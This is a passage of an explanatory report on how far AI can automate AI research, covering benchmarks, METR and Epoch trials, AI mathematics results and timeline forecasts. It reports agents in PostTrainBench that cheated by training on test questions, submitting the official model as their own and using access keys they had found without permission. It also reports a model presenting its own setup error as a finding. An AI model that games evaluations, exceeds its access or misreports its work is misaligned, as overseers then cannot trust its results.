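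Anthropic's own estimate in August was somewhat lower. In its risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

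### Contest ratings and users' speedup

None of these studies links a model's contest rating to how much the model speeds up its users. The trials compare AI with no AI, and the surveys cover AI tools in general. Comparing METR's two trials doesn't establish a link either. Contest ratings rose between them and the measured effect changed from a slowdown to a possible speedup, but the coding agents, the projects, the pay and most of the developers also changed.

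In early 2025, most of the participating developers worked with Claude, although R1 and o1 had far higher contest ratings than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They may have found Claude better for their projects, or just used what was convenient in Cursor, which METR had paid for.

A proper test would randomly assign one of two models to each task, using the same harness for both. Developers wouldn't be told which model they had. They would have AI on every task, so they would have much less reason to refuse to take part or to hold tasks back. The main obstacle would be the amount of data needed. The result for new developers in METR's second trial has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Cutting that to five points would take about six times as much data, and the difference between two good models could easily be smaller than five points.

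## How well AI does AI research tasks

METR ran a pilot trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model some extra training. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

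The pilot compares two AI models on a single task and doesn't include a comparison with work done without AI. The task can be graded by timing. Much of AI research has no such measure, and AI systems do much worse on those parts.

### Research engineering with a score

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven research-engineering problems. One is to speed up a fine-tuning script, and another is to build a harness that gets an old language model to solve contest problems. Each problem comes with a starting solution and a way to score improvements. METR rescaled the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1.

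Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the problems. When both sides had two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

METR could split an agent's hours into many short attempts and keep the best, and the humans' 32 hours were also spread over separate attempts. The agents tested ideas more than ten times as fast as people did, but they gained less from extra time.

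A RE-Bench task is much like a heuristic contest, with one problem, a score to improve and several hours to work. The main difference is that some RE-Bench experiments need expensive chips. Despite the similarity, DeepSeek's R1 did no better on RE-Bench than V3, even though R1's contest rating was 895 points higher.

The agents in the original study are long out of date. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, so humans probably no longer outperform agents at eight hours.

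AI has also made this kind of improvement in real training runs. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. It sped up one important operation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, because the operation was only a small part of the training.

### Training a model in ten hours

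*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training by themselves. Post-training turns a language model that has learned to continue text into a useful assistant.

An agent gets a small untuned model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. There are four models and seven benchmarks, which make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover maths, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

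In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The untuned model scored 0%. Claude collected 203,178 training examples, filtered out any that resembled the test, and started a training job that would have taken nearly 15 hours. The job timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete.

With less than four hours left, the agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples, and this run finished. The agent then tracked down a missing file that stopped the new model from loading, and measured a score of 28.7%. Another run, with 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the chip.

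The debugging was decent, but the planning, which coding contests barely test, was poor. A researcher watching the progress bar would have stopped the first run within minutes.

Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks into one average. Each benchmark's weight is

weight = 1 / (official score − untuned score)

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer post-trained. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. As a result, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points.

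In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 23.2%. The untuned models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. Even that may overstate the agent's ability. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untuned models scored 18.1% without any training. Untuned models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, so some of the agents' gains probably came from fixing that.

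Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a new method for such agents, includes results for several commercial ones on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B:

| Agent's model | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned Qwen3-4B) | 4.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 65% |
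| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 79% |
| None (official version) | 44.8% | 100% |

All three OpenAI models ran in the same harness, Codex, so better models probably account for most of the rise from 35% to 79%. The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, aren't in the table and may score higher.

The scores behind the average vary widely by task. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen beat the official one at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.6% against 49.2% in creative writing. Whether the grading is exact doesn't fully explain these differences. Competition maths has exact answers, yet the agent's version scored 15.0% against the official version's 26.7%. On health advice, which another language model grades, it came within about two points of the official version.

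Beating an official version is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agent only had to make the model good at one thing. It had ten hours to do this, whereas the developers used thousands of chip-hours to make a model that is good at many things.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official version of the model and submitting it as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues use a language model to look for runs that did either of the first two, and give those runs the untuned model's score. Hidden tests make such cheating hard in a contest, but a lab that hands its research to agents has to be able to detect it.

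### Contest skill and model training

Several models have both contest results and a score on PostTrainBench, which allows a rough check of whether the rankings agree.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar contest ratings, but on DeepSWE, an engineering benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Gemini scored 10%. On PostTrainBench, which tests model training, GPT-5.4 averaged 20.2% and Gemini 21.6%, a difference well within the noise. For this pair, contest ratings predicted model-training performance better than DeepSWE did.

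Kimi K2 Thinking solved about three times as many of UOJ-Bench's contest problems as Claude Opus 4.5 did. But when the two ran in the same harness on PostTrainBench, Claude scored 17.3% and Kimi 7.2%, slightly less than the untuned models score without an agent's work. Claude apparently ran without extended reasoning on UOJ-Bench, which may explain part of the reversal.

Two pairs are too few to support a conclusion, and the harness greatly affects scores here too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one.

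*InnovatorBench* covers more of what a researcher does when building a model. Its 20 tasks include collecting and filtering training data, and designing rewards for reinforcement learning, but each task still specifies what the agent should work on.

### Reproducing a published paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. They also had to submit a script that runs the experiments, which the testers then ran on a fresh computer to catch any agent that had simply copied the numbers from the paper.

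Grading is complicated because a paper's results seldom come out exactly the same twice. For each paper, the team and one of its original authors wrote a rubric in the form of a tree, dividing each branch into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these small requirements. Each gets a score of 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

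Suppose a paper's main experiment has weight 3 and a follow-up has weight 1. An agent that scores 60% on the main experiment and zero on the follow-up gets an overall score of (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 45%.

Some requirements check that the code looks correct, others that it ran, and others that the results match the paper's. Writing plausible code was much easier than matching the paper's results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% when graded only on its code, and its code-only scores correlated only weakly with its full scores (0.48).

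The main result was a score of 21.0%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness. On three of the papers, Starace and colleagues also recruited people with machine learning PhDs. The best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The agents' scripts were allowed up to 12 hours each but ran for an average of five and a half minutes, which suggests that the agents did not attempt much of the experimental work.

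These scores are from April 2025, when the best models had time horizons of an hour or two, so they're out of date. The design is still useful because it falls between a contest and real research. The agent can't see a score or the rubric while it works, so it has to work out which parts of the paper matter. But the paper gives it the question, the experimental design, the expected results and their interpretation.

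### Starting from the question alone

An agent that gets only a research question has to do all of those things itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of such agents. In each, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. Those researchers then graded what the agent produced.

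The papers are unpublished, so the agents can't look up the answer or remember it from training. Asking the authors to grade also makes sense, since they have thought about the question for longer than any reviewer would, but they might undervalue an approach that differs from theirs.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help. That is a big change since PaperBench, where agents mostly failed to get experiments to produce the right results. But the article's title states its verdict on the research as a whole. Two papers are a very small sample, and the article describes its evidence as early.

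Epoch AI reached the same conclusion with a separate test, InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) sums up the early evidence as "No".

### Epoch's test of its own work

Epoch has also tested models on its staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles.

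Epoch's staff graded the output by hand against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%.

In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models can do.

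This error differs from a bug in a contest program because the code ran and produced numbers, and no test would have failed. To catch it, a researcher has to question the experiment before believing a surprising result. Otherwise, researchers will base their next decision on a false finding.

In the second round, which Hong published on 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

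Those two models are nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which wasn't a precise guide to performance on Epoch's tasks in October either. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index that month and Fable 5.1 was slightly lower, at 166, but the two did equally well on the tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's top score rose by 17 points in less than a month and OpenAI's stayed the same.

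Even with a score of 82%, every one of those tasks still needed a person to find and fix what was wrong. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models get most of their points on the easier ones.

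The models came closest on the analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, Hong found four recurring weaknesses:

- The models reused existing ideas when they should have proposed new ones.
- They relied on their first attempt.
- They had trouble picking out the key findings.
- They preferred their own output to better work by humans.

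The last of these could be the most serious for automated research. Contest systems can use an exact checker to choose among hundreds of attempts, but on an open question the model has to choose using its own judgment. If that judgment is biased towards the model's own work, making more attempts will help much less. The same bias could affect any measurement in which models grade research, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development.

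ALE-Agent revised its program for four hours to win a heuristic contest, and it had a score that showed there was still room to improve. An article draft or a research plan has no such score, which may explain why an agent would rely on its first attempt.

The finding that no model passed any task has two limitations. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will always fail the rest, so the average score is a better measure of progress. Epoch also studies AI without building frontier models, so its work overlaps only partly with an AI lab's. For instance, its staff did not have to invent a training method.

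GDPx, another hand-built benchmark from the same month, ranks the two leaders in the opposite order. Its 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), alignment, chip design and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. When the benchmark came out at the start of November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%.

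Those totals don't show which model is the better researcher, because they mix research with finance and biology, and both leading models lose points when their safety systems refuse a task. But the totals suggest that the 17-point gap at Epoch is due as much to the kind of work Epoch tests as to one model being better in general. Kan and colleagues also describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, although it leads their table and solved a contest problem that only one of 519 strong human contestants solved.

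### Which steps AI can do

The six steps of AI research now have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step of AI research | Evidence of automation | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None in these tests | Models reused existing ideas in Epoch's research tasks |
| Designing an experiment | Some, when the goal is a score | Agents chose their own data and methods on PostTrainBench, but METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful |
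| Writing and debugging code | Strong | Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished papers |
| Running it on scarce computers | Some | Claude Opus 4.5 finished within ten hours, after wasting more than half of them |
| Interpreting noisy results | Very little | GPT-6 Astra reported its own setup error as a finding |
| Deciding what to do next | Some | Claude's choice of next step matched the researcher's 64% of the time in Anthropic's experiment |

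Contests also test coding, the strong row in the table, so contest results and research tests agree about it. Contests offer little information about the rows where the evidence is thin.

Some rows may be weak because their tasks are hard to test. An exact grader can mark thousands of programs in an hour, while the paper's authors had to read each agent's work on their question. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

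Epoch AI has proposed a finer breakdown that divides the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch's opinions, but repeating them every few months would show, as a single average can't, which tasks AI is taking over.

Evidence from inside a working lab is harder to break down by step. METR tentatively credits AI with most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more than AI in late 2025.

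Doubling a lab's speed doesn't require AI to be good at every step. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that engineering takes 60% of a lab's effort, and AI makes that part five times as fast while people do everything else at their old pace. The work would then take 0.4 + 0.6 / 5 = 0.52 of the original time, a speedup of about 1.9. METR's finding is therefore compatible with models that still can't choose a good question or tell a discovery from a mistake.

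In that example, even infinitely fast engineering would give a speedup of only 2.5, because the other 40% of the work would take just as long. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Either research judgment takes up less of a lab's time than the example assumes, or METR expects AI to help with more of that judgment soon. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

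## What followed when AI won mathematics contests

In mathematics, AI systems went from contest medals to famous open problems in little more than a year. This is the best available evidence that success in contests comes before success in research.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school pupils write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 22 July 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote.

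### From medals to open problems

Six weeks later, an unreleased OpenAI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which have each carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can.

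On 6 October, OpenAI released another 372 results, from about 4,000 problems it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 234, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues rated at least three of the results "Fields Medal level", after the best-known prize in mathematics.

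Later that month, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how strongly waves can concentrate when their size is averaged over time as well as space. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced this proof together with a result on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture only up to three dimensions. The three-dimensional proof was by Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl, and Tao (2026) had explained it to general readers two months earlier in *Rotating needles in space*.

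In November, the model finished proving that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n^(9/4) arithmetic operations when n is large. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that earlier methods took about n^2.371 operations and that many researchers expected the answer to be n^2. OpenAI published the faster method on 2 October and the proof that no method is faster on 24 November. Between those dates, several mathematicians re-proved the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave the algorithm in full.

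The most recent development is from 4 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes papers in which OpenAI disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure.

These are the intervals, to the nearest half month:

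| AI result in 2026 | Months after the 2025 gold medals | Months after the first perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 5 September | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Hundreds of open problems, 6 October | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| Local smoothing, 26 October | 15 | 3 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent, 24 November | 16 | 4 |
| Four-dimensional spheres, 4 December | 16.5 | 4.5 |

The last column compares two companies, since RedNote earned the perfect score and OpenAI produced the proofs. OpenAI's unreleased model might have earned a perfect score months earlier, so the column is weak evidence of how long either company needed.

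AI had also found new proofs before anyone reported a perfect score. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes models solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős earlier in the year, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. In June, Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown maths videos, about AI discovering proofs. The interval could therefore be negative or as long as 16.5 months, depending on which contest result and which research result a forecaster picks.

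Programming had a similar interval. OpenAI solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, and its faster method for multiplying matrices came 13 months later. But that method came from the same burst of AI mathematics, so it is hardly an independent case. It is also research on algorithms, which is much closer to contest programming than most AI research is.

### Why the models improved

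OpenAI gives a lot of the credit to a better model. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that it started work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and because of a "step change in performance of our internal model".

Finding the proof also took a great deal of computing. OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The October results were far cheaper, which suggests that such long computation isn't essential. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these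 results came from one prompt to one agent. If every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the true cost per result would be about 11 times higher, which is still cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

Proof checking seems to have mattered more for confirming the Navier–Stokes proof than for finding it. The agents finished the proof first, and then GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof.

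Exact checking may have mattered more in training, where the results of Lean's proof checks could serve as a reward. The October release includes compute estimates, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but nothing about how OpenAI trained the model. So outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from general reasoning and how much from targeted practice on proofs.

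The independence of the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions. By his account, the company did not answer that question but told him that the model did not look up user data. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful, because it helps a team choose which problem to assign 10,000 agents to. The 88 hours may therefore leave out some of the work behind the result.

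### Patel's argument

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in maths was a major reason for the change.

Patel starts with how quickly models improved at maths. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve school contest problems, and by September 2026 one had solved a Millennium problem.

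The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is "currently very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but argues that if AI can solve a Millennium problem without these abilities, then they aren't necessary for some very important results.

Patel also thinks that solving well-specified problems is worth more in AI research than in maths. Mathematicians want to understand things, and concepts such as the group or the coordinate grid have been worth far more to them than the answer to any single conjecture. AI labs mostly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and will use one that works even if nobody knows why. Working through the equivalent of thousands of conjectures could therefore be very valuable to them.

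His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its main ingredient, attention, already existed. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by connecting existing ideas. AI systems are very good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields and can keep trying for a very long time, so they might find many more such combinations.

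This is plausible, but it's easier to see the right combination in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other promising combinations to choose from, and would have needed to train models to find out which one worked.

Patel may also concede too much about maths. He says progress has been concentrated in areas where results are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. But Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

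His argument from spending is weaker. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. That is good evidence that they find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

### Defining the target

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that most of the work of building advanced AI is turning a vague goal into a number that models can't game.

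*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good metrics already exist. The main one is loss on held-out text, which measures how badly a model predicts writing it has not seen. Patel also suggests testing how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open maths problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. General improvements should show up on many of these metrics at once. Reasoning models, for example, started out on school maths and simple coding but proved useful for much else.

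Wu's other point was that someone has to create the training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so Patel expects that AI will be able to as well.

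That is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for the later stages. Surge AI, for example, needed experts to write its engineering tasks and decide what counted as success on each. AI could take over that work too, but loss on held-out text wouldn't measure how good its tasks were.

### The debate with Erdil

On 27 November, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Erdil's main doubt was whether AI that is good at research would go on to cause a "software-only singularity", in which better AI systems use a fixed supply of chips and data so much more efficiently that they produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence was too thin for a higher estimate (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what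 we should do next*). Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ more about dates. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store.

The maths results do little to settle this disagreement. Working on a proof takes computing power, but checking it doesn't require training another model. The fixed supply of chips that Erdil describes limits AI research much more than maths, because AI experiments also need those chips.

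### Checking a proof and checking an experiment

OpenAI's model made no progress on about 91% of the problems it tried in October, but these failures hardly mattered. If ideas for improving AI training fail just as often, a lab would have to test many to find a few that work. If each test takes a week on a large cluster of chips, a lab with ten such clusters would need nearly eight years to test 4,000 ideas.

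Noise makes this worse. Suppose 90 of 1,000 ideas work, and an experiment approves 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. It approves 72 good ideas and about 46 bad ones, so roughly four in ten of the apparent discoveries are false. Running the experiment again on those 118 ideas would leave about 58 good ones and two bad ones. The 118 extra runs are easy to do if each takes ten minutes, but very expensive if each takes a week.

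Lean has no such error rate, although checking in maths isn't perfect either. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and many of OpenAI's results have no Lean proof. In October, the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had been checked in Lean, after a sign error was found.

Plenty of AI research resembles the maths case. Anyone can time a training program, and loss on held-out text is an exact number. Researchers can first try many ideas on small models, using little compute. Patel's comparison is reasonable for this kind of work, which AI systems already do well. The comparison fails when a lab has to confirm an improvement on a much larger model, because each exact measurement then requires a huge training run.

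A problem with an exact answer may also not be the one that matters in practice. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in AI training, but Maier explains that the 9/4 result won't change practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger. AlphaEvolve's much more modest rewrite of one operation did cut Gemini's training time, because DeepMind had measured speed on real chips.

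Sometimes researchers don't agree on the goal. A change in training might make a model better at maths, worse at writing and slightly less honest, and researchers can't settle by measurement whether that is an improvement. Mathematicians have a similar problem with new concepts. Patel and Sanderson discussed in their interview how a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify. AI labs find out sooner, because they can see whether an idea helps their next model, but the number of large models they train in a year is far smaller than the number of proofs Lean can check in a day.

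## Using these measures to forecast automated AI research

To estimate when AI research will be automated, a forecaster has to convert measurements such as time horizons and speedups into a rate of research progress. Two published models do this step by step. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built the more detailed one, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built the simpler one.

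### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. Stage 1 ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Stage 2 ends with an AI that matches the company's best human researcher in research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In stage 3, AI improves itself until it either becomes superintelligent or needs more chips to keep improving.

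The same calculation runs through every stage:

1. Multiply the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the software. The result is called effective compute. A lab with twice the chips, and methods that need a third as much computing for the same result, has six times the effective compute.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks.
3. Combine human and AI coding labour with the computing available for experiments, to get the rate at which the lab can run experiments.
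4. Multiply that rate by research taste, because well-chosen experiments teach more.
5. The resulting research effort improves the software, although each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Better software raises effective compute, and the calculation starts again.

The hardest number to estimate is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project originally estimated it by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing what horizon would be long enough. That guess isn't stable. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from a three-year horizon (at 80% success) to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

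In mid-2026, AI Futures Project added two alternatives, AI company revenue and the speedup that AI gives programmers. It now puts the most weight on the speedup. A simple version of this method assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. (The 1 comes off because a speedup of 1 means AI makes no difference.) Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder:

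months needed = 5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21

That gives roughly the spring of 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Months needed |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs a speedup of 32 | 25 |
| Starting speedup of 1.04 | 44 |

The 1.04 comes from METR's second trial of developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. The doubling time has weaker support. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from comparing different people and averages. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time than the surveys imply, partly in deference to two colleagues.

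In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The mid-2026 update brought the project's dates slightly closer again. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a law or a voluntary pause would delay them.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from horizons, revenue and speedups, which made him more confident. I hesitate to count these as three separate confirmations, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

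### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8 and drops time horizons altogether. In the AI Futures Model, a single assumption about whether the horizon trend speeds up could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's model follows f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and AI's share takes almost no time, so the same staff get through 1 / (1 − f) times as much work. The share depends on effective compute E:

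f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v (ln E − ln H)))

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa assumed f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times.

At the middle of Kwa's ranges, where f is 37.5% and 1/v is 2.85, reaching 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace never changed, f would reach 99% in the second half of 2031. Using the ends of Kwa's range for 1/v would move the date to about the start of 2029 or to mid-2034. In the full model, automation speeds up software progress, but computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and improvements get harder to find. Its median date is late 2032.

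The step from labour to research output is

research output = (human labour / (1 − f))^α × computing power^ζ

In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so doubling labour raises research output by only 16%. Automating 99% of the work multiplies labour by 100, but output rises only about 2.6-fold unless the lab also gets more chips. Most of the growth in this model therefore comes from computing power.

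That is hard to reconcile with METR's later estimate for Anthropic, which implies that AI alone raised the company's pace of improvement to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. With α at 0.21, such an increase would require a twelvefold labour speedup. Labour may matter more than Kwa assumed, AI may help in ways other than saving labour, or the Anthropic estimate may be too high. The comparison is also rough, because the Anthropic figure measures benchmark progress.

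Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the project. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The model is hard to check against the past because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### Why neither model uses contest ratings

None of Kwa's eight parameters is a contest rating, and neither are the three measures the AI Futures Project uses to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. Ratings could still influence the project's forecasts indirectly, because it based its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on a variety of metrics. Contest ratings are a metric of this kind, since they put people and AI on one scale.

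A contest rating would make a poor direct input to a forecast because nobody knows what rating to extrapolate to. For the coding speedup, the project can at least argue for a value between 20 and 32. AI has already passed the highest human contest rating, but AI companies still employ programmers, so outperforming every human in contests is evidently not enough to qualify as an Automated Coder. Contests against people also stop giving a usable rating once an AI is better than all of them.

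### What faster coding is worth

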